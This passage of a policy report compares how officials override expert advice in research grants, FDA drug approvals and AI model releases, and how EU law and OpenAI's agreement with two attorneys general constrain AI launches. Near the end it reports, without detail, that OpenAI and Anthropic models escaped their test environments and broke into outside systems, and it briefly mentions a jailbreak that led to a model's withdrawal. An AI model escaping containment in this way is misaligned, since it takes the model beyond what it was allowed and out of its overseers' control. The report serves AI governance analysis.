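But neither scale gives a score until someone has run the tests, and on 12 June officials had to decide within hours. CNAS proposes a standing team of testers, which could shorten the wait, but for a day or two officials would still have a confirmed jailbreak without knowing how severe it was. The government would need a separate rule for that period, such as a pause of at most three days, during which it must give the developer the full report.

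## Research grants: when officials depart from reviewers' scores

Agencies that fund research have an agreed scale, which the officials who withdrew Fable 5 did not. Outside experts score each proposal, and an official then decides which to fund. Researchers can therefore count how often officials depart from the scores and check what the chosen projects produced. In August 2025 the Trump administration gave political appointees a larger role in these decisions. The available studies suggest that specialists inside an agency can depart from scores without an obvious loss, but the studies did not cover political appointees in the United States.

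### From scores to awards

For years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sent each grant application to one of about 200 committees of scientists. Up to three members read the application and scored it on significance, approach, innovation, the investigator's skill and the research environment. They were supposed to ignore the budget. The committee rejected the weakest 40 to 50 per cent without discussion and debated the rest, which every member then scored anonymously. NIH averaged these scores and turned them into percentiles, where a lower number is better.

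The application then went to one of NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute. The institute usually funded applications from the best score down until its money ran out. In 2013 only 14 per cent of applications succeeded.

The director of each NIH institute makes the final funding decision and the committees only advise, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (2021). Some institutes keep close to the ranking, while others may fund an application at the 30th percentile and turn down a better-ranked one at the 25th.

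Such exceptions can introduce bias. One of the article's authors estimated that, among applications in one sample with scores between the 35th and 59th percentiles, institutes funded about 119 from white lead researchers and none from Black lead researchers. But Black researchers submit about 1.5 per cent of all applications. If they made up the same share of this group, an even-handed process would have given them about two awards, so zero could be due to chance.

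Because the budget is fixed, an institute that funds a proposal from far down the ranking has to refuse one from higher up, so a permissive override also brings a restrictive one. A poor score is a milder warning than a failed safety test, because it means that reviewers expect less from the research rather than that they expect it to hurt anyone.

### The order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", whose oversight system depends on a "senior appointee" at each agency. Seger (2025) explains in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* that the term includes presidential appointees and non-career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the federal civil service.

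A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Executive Branch Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), compares the order with earlier practice. Career experts and peer reviewers used to oversee awards, judging proposals on merit, impact and the purpose Congress had set. Under the order, political appointees oversee awards, which must fit the agency's priorities and "the national interest". Peer review, previously a core tool, becomes "advisory only".

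That last change is smaller than it sounds, at least at NIH, where peer review was already advisory. The order's more important change is to who decides and on what grounds. An institute director who passes over a well-scored proposal can be expected to give scientific reasons, whereas an appointee can cite the national interest, which is broad enough to justify refusing almost any proposal.

An elected government has a good claim to decide what public money is for. Cancer experts can rank cancer proposals, but their expertise doesn't help them judge whether the country should spend less on cancer and more on batteries. The White House also said it wanted to end "offensive waste of tax dollars", and scientists who review one another's proposals may be slow to notice waste in their own field.

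A government can set its priorities before anyone applies, by announcing what it will fund. Every applicant then knows the priorities, and reviewers can score proposals against them. If an appointee applies a priority only after seeing the ranked list, with the applicants' names on it, outsiders will struggle to tell the priority from a favour or a grudge.

Seger, writing for a federation of scientific societies, calls the order the latest attempt to "subvert" peer review. The federation's members have an interest in keeping scientists in charge of grants, but Arnold & Porter also describes a marked departure from norms that both parties had accepted.

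The order would also make it much easier for agencies to cancel grants midway, which could do more damage than refusing them. A refused applicant can try another funder, but a laboratory that loses its grant in the second year may have to dismiss staff and abandon the study.

The order's practical reach depends on later guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, and perhaps on new regulations. Agencies must carry it out in a way "consistent with applicable law". The order does not set out any enforceable rights, so a refused applicant would need another legal basis for a challenge.

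### AI research grants

There is no documented case of an official refusing an AI research grant that reviewers had scored well enough to fund, whether the subject was safety, bias or misinformation. The order applies to federal grantmaking in general, so it affects agencies that support AI research, such as the National Science Foundation.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that officials have followed the scores. To identify such a refusal, an outsider would need the proposal's score, the winning proposals' scores, and the reason for the decision. Agencies seldom publish scores for rejected proposals. A count of refusals would also miss any AI grant that an agency awarded and later cancelled.

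Refusing to fund a highly ranked proposal could weaken AI evaluations without contradicting any technical finding. Suppose reviewers rank a proposal for a better test of deception in AI models third out of fifty, and an appointee refuses it as outside the agency's priorities. Evaluators will lack a test that they could have used on the next ten models, even though the appointee has not ignored a warning about any model.

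### How well scores predict results

NIH reviewers' scores help predict what a grant will produce, so officials who ignore them lose useful information. Among 137,215 research grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations, 14 per cent fewer later patents and 19 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 1 per cent. The drop in highly cited papers indicates that reviewers were not simply rewarding safe, dull work.

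These figures compare grants that the same committee assessed in the same year. They also adjust for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants, degrees and institution. Reviewers therefore seem to have found something in the proposals that an official could not have learned from a CV.

However, the scores are a poor guide to any single choice. On these figures, an application scored five points worse than another would produce about 8 per cent fewer citations, or roughly 22 fewer against an average of 291. But citations varied so much from grant to grant (the standard deviation was 574) that the worse-scored application would often do better.

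*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scores of 20 or better and concluded that the scores did little to separate the more productive grants from the less productive ones. Most funding decisions in this range are close, so this is where an official is most likely to be choosing between good proposals.

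A few departures near the cut-off will therefore do little measurable harm, but many large departures could do measurable harm. If an agency replaced a thousand average grants with ones that scored ten points worse, and the relationship held, it would lose more than 40,000 citations. This figure captures only part of what NIH wants from its money, because citations measure other scientists' attention and not the benefit to patients.

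These data cover only grants that NIH funded, so it is hard to judge what officials lose by refusing a good proposal. The data contain more evidence about funding proposals with poor scores. About 1 per cent of the funded grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and NIH had funded them out of order. These grants did better than their scores predicted, so officials seem to have chosen well when they made rare exceptions. They might choose less well if they made exceptions often, because they presumably start with the strongest cases.

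### ARPA-E: specialists who often depart from scores

Officials at the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency for high-risk energy research, routinely depart from reviewers' scores. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Congress gave ARPA-E's programme directors significant discretion in recommending projects and did not tie them strictly to those scores. The directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms.

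Each director designs a programme with specific technical targets and invites proposals. Outside experts, usually two to four of them, score each proposal from 1 to 5. In most programmes, they assess likely impact, scientific merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The director reads the reviews and the applicant's reply, then sends recommendations to the head of the agency, who nearly always accepts them.

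Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared officials' funding choices with a strict ranking by score, using the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. They counted a funded proposal as "promoted" if its average score was too low for it to have been funded under that ranking. One battery programme funded nine of 74 proposals, including some with very low scores.

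The 165 completed projects had received $393 million in total, and the directors had promoted 55 per cent of them. If the directors had ignored the scores, the share would have been about 69 per cent. The scores influenced the directors, but much less than they would have under a strict ranking.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about, especially if one reviewer was enthusiastic. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 2 would have had a better chance than one with three 4s. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers described as "creative". These preferences make sense for an agency that wants a few breakthroughs and can tolerate many failures. Approving AI models this way would be dangerous, because one evaluator's enthusiasm should not cancel out another's finding of a serious risk.

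The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures of publications, patent applications and commercial progress, such as attracting private investment. However, projects that directors chose despite a particularly low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent disadvantage across the measures.

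The finding of "no consistent difference" is only weak evidence that promoted projects do as well as others, because the sample of 165 projects is small. Promoted projects were about 5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 20 points less likely, which would be a serious drawback of discretion, to about 10 points more likely.

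The study also cannot show how the rejected high-scoring projects would have performed. Goldstein and Kearney would have got the same results even if those projects would have produced twice as much as the ones funded in their place. The longest projects had begun only six years before the study period ended, whereas ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, which may take decades. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

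### Kazakhstan: discretion close to government

A 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan was closer to political control. Until 2011, the country's science ministry distributed money at administrators' full discretion, without peer review. A new law then required anonymous outside reviewers and created national scientific councils to make the final decisions. Scientists and industry proposed council members, but the ministry approved them, and some members were officials or business representatives without a relevant scientific background.

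In 2017 three experts scored each of 4,488 applications, and at least two of the three had to be international scholars. The councils discussed the applications, starting with the best scores, and voted in secret. They did not have to explain their decisions. Council members could apply for grants as long as they left the room while their colleagues discussed their proposals.

*Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) tested what distinguished the 1,097 winners. Each extra point in an applicant's score, out of 36, multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.26. But being a council member multiplied them by about 20, after allowing for scores, publications and previous grants. An applicant with a 24 per cent chance, the average in this competition, would have had about an 86 per cent chance as a council member. Working at the same organisation as a member raised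 the odds by about three-quarters. Women had about 20 per cent lower odds than comparable men.

Superior talent is unlikely to explain such a large advantage, because the outside reviewers had not given council members higher scores than other applicants, though members may have been better scientists in ways that the statistics did not capture. Having members leave the room was a poor safeguard, because they could support one another's proposals and expect the same in return.

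Favouritism explains only part of the result. More than half of the winners had neither high scores nor useful connections. Medeuov and colleagues suggest that the councils handed out much of the money almost at random, perhaps because they feared that leaving some unspent would shrink their next budget. The ministry later took the final decision away from council members, who now score proposals alongside outside reviewers.

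The losing applicants could protest because the ministry published the average scores, which let them show that proposals with mediocre scores had beaten theirs.

### Specialists and political appointees

| | ARPA-E programme directors | Kazakh councils in 2017 | US senior appointees under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Technical experts on three-year terms | Scientists, officials and business representatives, with ministry approval | Presidential appointees and other non-career officials |
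| Grounds for departing from scores | Technical judgement and the needs of the programme | No reasons required | Agency priorities and the national interest |
| Effect on who wins | Disputed and "creative" proposals do better | Council members do much better | Not tested |
| Effect on research results | No consistent short-term difference | Not measured | Not tested |

The evidence for letting officials depart from reviewers' scores comes from officials who knew the subject. An ARPA-E director can tell when a reviewer is commenting on something outside their field and give that review less weight. Directors also see the whole programme, whereas half of the reviewers assessed six proposals or fewer. A director may choose a lower-scoring battery design because the higher-scoring ones all rely on the same material and could all fail for the same reason.

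A political appointee who oversees hundreds of grants in many fields will rarely be able to make such judgements. Even appointees who are scientists would be experts in only a few of the subjects they decide on. An appointee is better placed to notice that two programmes duplicate each other or that a grant no longer serves its purpose. Such problems are a much stronger reason to change a programme's budget or aims than to change the reviewers' ranking within it.

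Specialists can abuse discretion too. ARPA-E's directors come from the same research community as the applicants and may want to help former colleagues. The agency assigns another director when there is a conflict of interest. This is a better safeguard than Kazakhstan's, but Goldstein and Kearney did not test whether it prevents favouritism.

This evidence does not prove that political appointees would choose worse research. The Kazakh study measured who received funding, not what they did with it, and its councils included many working scientists. The success of ARPA-E's directors does not support the 2025 order either, because the order gives discretion to different people for different reasons.

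Agencies could allow a proper test of overrides by recording each proposal's score, the appointee's decision and the reason for any departure from the score. Researchers could then track the well-scored proposals that appointees rejected but other funders later supported. If those projects did much better than the ones appointees chose instead, this would show that the overrides had led to worse funding choices.

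## Medicines: a field where overrides are recorded and counted

Researchers can already do much of the counting for medicines that they cannot yet do for political overrides of grant scores. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a panel of outside experts to vote in public before it decides whether a company may sell a drug. It goes against the vote between one time in eight and one time in five, depending on who counts and when. Most of these disagreements are between two groups of specialists. Open overrides by politicians are much rarer, and a federal judge ruled that a Health Secretary's 2011 override was arbitrary.

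### Why the vote does not bind

A drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new product. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids anyone to market a new drug without an approved application. FDA staff review the company's trials, and the Commissioner, who heads the agency, may also ask an advisory committee for its opinion. eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, calls this consultation "a matter of discretion".

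Most committee members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. They hear from the company and from FDA staff, then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The law requires the meetings to be open, with rare exceptions, and the FDA publishes the voting results in its minutes.

The Commissioner then has "sole discretion" over what to do, according to the regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*. A decent reason for this is that FDA reviewers work through the whole application, while committee members get a summary and usually a single meeting. Members also answer only the question the FDA has written for them.

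### How often the FDA goes against its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA eventually did. Of these meetings, 271 concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses for existing ones and 27 concerned safety measures, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The FDA departed from the advice in about 83 cases (22 per cent). It was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

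This makes the FDA look far more cautious than its committees, mainly because committees usually vote in favour. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was stricter after 23 per cent of favourable votes. That implies roughly 270 favourable votes and 106 unfavourable ones, so the FDA must have been more lenient after about 20 per cent of the unfavourable ones, which is nearly the same rate.

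The FDA was more likely to disagree with a committee when the committee's members were divided, which is sensible because a vote of 12 to 8 is a weaker signal than one of 20 to 0. Zhang and colleagues found no link between these disagreements and media coverage or committee members' conflicts of interest.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 per cent. When it disagreed about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than its advisers. These findings seem at first to contradict the older count, and the table shows why the two studies' results differ.

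| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers in favour, drug not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Advisers against, drug approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The totals differ because the second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its committees in 22 of the 30 disagreements, close to the three-quarters in the older study. But some of those 22 were only delays, and the FDA later approved most of the drugs. It also approved drugs that committees had rejected, often years later, when companies may have produced better evidence. An approval based on new evidence does not contradict the old vote, just as withdrawing Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's warning did not contradict an earlier clearance. However, the FDA seldom asked its advisers whether the new evidence had changed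 their minds.

A few cases are clearer. Committees voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results came in, but the FDA approved both before then.

High agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't prove that the advisers influence it either. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, may predict what it would have done anyway, or may sit on a committee that the FDA has organised to get the answer it wants. The agency also chooses when to consult them. It held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half to 6 per cent.

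The work of preparing for meetings could be part of the explanation. But the FDA also has a reason to avoid votes it might lose, because it cites supportive votes in its public statements and polls show falling trust in it. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the FDA authorised the dose without asking the committee again. An agency that stops asking its committees will have fewer overrides on its record, even if it gives their advice little weight.

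None of these figures is a base rate for non-technical overrides, because the people who disagree with the committees are mostly the FDA's own scientists and doctors. There are very few known cases of a politician overruling the FDA.

### The Health Secretary and the emergency contraceptive

Plan B One-Step is a single pill that reduces the risk of pregnancy after unprotected sex and works best within 24 hours. In 2011 girls under 17 needed a prescription for it, and everyone else had to show proof of age at a pharmacy. That February the manufacturer, Teva, asked the FDA to remove the age limit, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*. FDA scientists reviewed the data and agreed, and the Commissioner, a physician named Margaret Hamburg, agreed with them.

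On 7 December Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered Hamburg to refuse. The FDA is part of her department, but no cabinet member had ever publicly overruled one of its decisions, according to a New York Times article that the court later quoted. This restrictive override was unusually clear because both women published their reasons on the same day.

Sebelius argued that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which a girl might buy the pill. She wrote that about 10 per cent of girls start menstruating by the age of 11.1, and that the youngest think and behave differently from older teenagers. Her concern had some merit, and President Obama supported her, saying she could not be confident that a 10- or 11-year-old should be able to buy the drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

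In 2003 an FDA advisory committee voted 23 to 4 to recommend selling an earlier version of this pill without a prescription or age limit, but the FDA rejected the advice. In 2009 Judge Edward Korman ruled that the agency had bowed to pressure from the Bush White House, and sent the matter back to it. He ruled again in April 2013, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*. Under American administrative law, an agency may change its policy if it admits and explains the change, but a court can overturn an irrational departure from a settled policy as "arbitrary and capricious". Korman applied this general rule, then went through Sebelius's reasons one by one.

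- **Missing data.** The FDA had told Teva that it did not need a minimum number of 11- to 13-year-olds in its study. So few girls of that age use the drug that researchers would have struggled to find them. Sebelius had rejected the application for lacking data that her own department's experts had waived.
- **Immaturity.** A senior FDA official had explained years earlier that such differences affect a girl's decision to have sex, not her ability to take a pill correctly. When researchers tested the label on girls aged 12 to 17, between 83 and 96 per cent understood each of its six main points. The 12- to 14-year-olds were never more than 10 percentage points behind the older ones.
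- **Harm.** Sebelius did not identify any. The FDA lets shops sell Alli, a weight-loss drug it considers unsuitable for under-18s, with only a warning on the label.
- **Everyone else.** Even if she was right about 11-year-olds, she gave no reason to refuse the pill to girls of 13 to 16.

Under Rudner's argument, a leader may ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse. But Sebelius asked for more evidence about a drug with mild side effects than the FDA asks for about riskier drugs. Korman noted that 12 per cent of Americans over 16 cannot read well enough to follow a prescription label, and no Secretary had ever demanded proof that every buyer of a drug could understand its label.

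Korman's treatment of expertise matters more for other fields. Judges normally defer to an agency on scientific questions because it knows more than they do, and the government's lawyers claimed this deference for Sebelius. Korman refused it because Sebelius had made the decision herself, against the FDA's judgement, and had no scientific expertise. He also doubted that she had the power to give the order, since Congress had told the Secretary to act "through the Commissioner" in these matters. On this reasoning, a leader who overrules her experts cannot claim the deference that courts give to their expertise.

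Korman also called her motives "obviously political", since she acted shortly before an election year and never gave the court a sworn explanation. His ruling did not depend on this circumstantial evidence, because he found her reasons too weak even "with eyes shut to the motivation".

The ruling has limits as a precedent. Only an appeals court could review the refusal of Teva's application, and Teva had not appealed. Korman ruled instead on a separate petition from campaigners for wider access, which the FDA had rejected five days after Sebelius's order because it lacked the same data. He ordered the FDA to grant the petition within 30 days. On 10 June the government announced that it would drop its appeal, according to JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013), so no higher court decided whether a Secretary may overrule the FDA. The ruling came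 more than nine years after the advisers' vote.

### Aducanumab: specialists overrule specialists

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an independent committee predicted that they would fail. Biogen later analysed more data and announced that one of the trials had succeeded. The FDA's own experts disagreed about the results. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* described the statisticians' assessment as critical and the neurology reviewers' as glowing.

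The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. The last of its four questions was whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. On the question that went best for Biogen, five voted yes and six were uncertain. Some members also complained that the FDA and Biogen had submitted a joint briefing document, which made it hard to tell the regulator's view from the company's (Oakes, 2020, *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*).

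The FDA approved the drug anyway, on 7 June 2021. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce, describes how the agency reached that decision, based on an 18-month inquiry. For nine months the agency had considered ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. On 7 April an internal council of FDA experts reacted unfavourably. Within three weeks the agency had switched to "accelerated approval", which accepts a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab removes amyloid plaque from the brain, and the FDA accepted this as a sufficient surrogate.

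The FDA could therefore say that it had not contradicted the vote, because the committee had never voted on accelerated approval. In Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question*, one committee member said that the agency had expressly ruled out that route at the meeting. Accelerated approval is a legitimate, existing route, but switching to it after the drug had failed to convince the advisers on the ordinary standard looks very much like changing a threshold once the result is in. The FDA could have gone back to the committee to ask whether removing plaque was likely to help patients, and it is hard to see why it didn't unless it expected the committee to vote no again.

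This override came from within the FDA, not from a minister or chief executive. Billy Dunn, the doctor who ran the agency's neuroscience office, sent Biogen the approval letter, and the internal discussions took place among the agency's own experts. Overrides therefore don't come only from people who don't understand the evidence.

A better explanation may be how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. Dunn had suggested a formal meeting after the trials stopped, and FDA staff then spent a year analysing the data jointly with the company. The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, but the FDA could not give a total because it had not kept a clear record. Staff who had spent a year helping to build the case may have found it hard to reject, though this is a guess about their motives. The FDA's internal review found nothing inappropriate in the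 contacts before Biogen applied, but it concluded that the joint briefing document had been a mistake given how sharply the agency's own offices disagreed.

Three committee members resigned within days. David Knopman, a neurologist who had not voted because he had worked on the trials, said he did not "wish to be part of a sham process", according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. Joel Perlmutter objected that the FDA had decided without going back to the committee, according to Newser's *FDA Advisers Quit Over Alzheimer's Drug*. Aaron Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He later co-wrote the study of committee votes by Daval and colleagues, so its concern about the FDA's use of advisers comes partly from someone who had resigned in protest.

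Other people also had to decide whether to use the drug, which limited the damage. Several large hospitals, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs turned it down. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, agreed to cover it only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had imagined peak sales of $18 billion a year, at an initial price of $56,000 per patient, but sold $3 million worth in 2021. It gave up the drug in February 2024, citing financial concerns, and planned to stop supplying existing patients that November, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback* (Gutis, 2020).

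The FDA's reliance on amyloid as a surrogate for patient benefit may have been defensible. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid plaque, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That result came 15 months after the FDA's decision, and although it makes the surrogate more plausible, it doesn't show that aducanumab helped anyone.

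### What carries over to AI

The published vote would be the easiest of these practices for AI developers to copy. Before each major release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could publish the question its members answered and how many said yes. After twenty releases, outsiders could work out how often the chief executive went against the group, and in which direction. At present, they cannot tell whether this happened for even one release unless someone leaks the group's advice.

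The vote would mean little if the people who wanted the launch had also written the briefing. It would also help if evaluators who disagreed each put their views in writing. For every new drug application, the FDA compiles an "action package" containing the relevant reviews, and it publishes review documents after approval. These used to include a separate review from each discipline, but in 2019 the agency began to use a single integrated review instead. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, challenged the change in court. It had a point, because if the FDA had merged its reviews of aducanumab into one, the advisers and the public might never have learned how strongly the statisticians objected.

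Until September 2025, the FDA treated its letters refusing unapproved drugs as confidential, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026). Outsiders could usually read why the agency had approved a drug against advice, but not why it had refused one. A register of overrides in AI decisions should include the reasons for restrictive decisions too, because the Fable 5 case shows that they can be just as hard to justify as permissive ones.

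Court review applies less well to AI. Korman could test Sebelius's reasons because a statute set the question the FDA had to answer, and because agencies must give reasons for their decisions. Anthropic could use similar arguments against the Pentagon. But a company is not a government agency, so if it releases its own model against its evaluators' advice, nobody can ask a judge to set the release aside as arbitrary and capricious.

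Medicines also have a different default from AI models. If advisers tell the FDA that the evidence for a drug is too weak, the drug stays off the market until someone signs an approval. American AI models need no licence, so evaluators who object to a release need someone to step in and stop it.

Speed is another obstacle. Among drugs the FDA approved after a favourable vote, the median wait was 74 days. At that pace, a committee reviewing GPT-4o's frequent updates would often have been voting on a version customers no longer used. It would make more sense to hold a full vote when a model crosses a threshold and give a smaller standing group the power to pause updates between votes.

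The weakness of the tests is harder to fix. A drug trial can measure whether patients get better, but a result such as the hypothetical Heron's 3 of 10 is only a surrogate for real harm, and perhaps a weaker one than plaque is for memory loss. Drug law at least requires a company that relies on a surrogate to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Biogen had until August 2029 to finish its trial. That is far too long for an AI model, but a developer could publish at launch how well it expects its safeguards to work, then report the actual figures a month later.

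## Laws and agreements that limit the decision-maker

AI companies in the European Union and the United States can release a model without a licence. If a chief executive wants to release a model despite tests showing serious danger, someone else has to intervene. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, a committee of OpenAI's board can halt the company's releases, and California can fine a company for breaking its own safety rules. The people who run the tests have none of these powers. So far, only OpenAI's committee appears to have delayed a model.

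### The EU's scientists can warn, but the Commission decides

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

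A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office. The panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, require more than half of the members to agree and to give reasons.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, is a former Finnish minister of public administration, so a non-technical decision-maker makes the final decision here too. Leaving a model on sale without looking into an alert about it would be a permissive override. It would be easier to examine than most, because the panel would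 have put its reasons in writing.

| Power | What it allows | Use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The panel warns the AI Office about a model | None reported |
| Request for information | The AI Office demands documents and answers from a developer | First requests on 29 August, more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Evaluation | The AI Office examines the model itself if the answers are insufficient | None reported |
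| Restriction or recall | The Commission limits the model's availability in the EU or takes it off the market | None reported |

In its August requests, the Commission asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It then asked about the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models that were supposed to stay inside test environments. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so it can influence enforcement without sending an alert.

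Virkkunen described this as a step before any investigation, though some news reports called it an investigation. She told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission always begins with requests for information and may open investigations later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission can restrict a model only over dangers it knows about. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

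The Act may also apply too late. Some lawyers think it does not cover the summer's incidents because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, saying in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules apply during testing only if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

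Even on the official's reading, the Commission would have little power over a chief executive deciding whether to launch a model after an alarming test result, because it could act only once the model was on sale. Acting then would still be useful for a model that runs on the company's own servers, which the company can switch off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

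### The duty to find the risk acceptable

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A signatory must judge a model's risks acceptable before launching it, and must record its reasons in a report on the model.

The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for testers who fail to draw out everything a model can do, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model used throughout, decides in advance that completing half of the simulated attacks would be unacceptable. Heron completes three out of ten, but the evaluators think a more skilled tester could get it to complete six. With a margin of that size, the company has to treat the result as six out of ten and hold the model back.

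The required safety margin limits how generously a leader can read a borderline result. However, the company sets both the criteria and the margin, then decides whether the model has met them. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the margin out. A chief executive who launches a model despite calling its risk unacceptable breaks the Code, but she can comply by persuading herself that the risk is acceptable, unless the AI Office challenges her reasoning.

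The Code makes it harder to hide who made a decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system is sound. The company must describe this allocation in its safety framework and give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A framework that refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", as Google DeepMind's did, would be unlikely to meet this standard. But a company could meet it and still give the final decision to an executive who wants to launch.

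### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

Charity law provided the strongest check on a single company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have objected, but in October 2025 they agreed not to in return for a list of commitments.

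The most important commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that had four members at the time. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand extra protections or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's leaders therefore cannot answer the committee's objections just by showing that a model is below every threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

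The committee's work covers faults that the framework's three risk categories miss. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee considers the whole range of safety and security issues, not just existential concerns. The article gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harmed people's mental health. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was arguably a mild case, and it crossed none of the framework's thresholds.

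The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds several protections:

- The committee gets "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation.
- On these matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
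- Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over it. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings planned to monitor the company every quarter. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," she told Delaware Public Media (2025).

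The agreement mainly protected a power the committee already had. OpenAI (2025) had written in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. A company can quietly withdraw a power it has granted voluntarily, but after October 2025 OpenAI had to give notice before withdrawing this one, and two public officials had grounds to take it to court.

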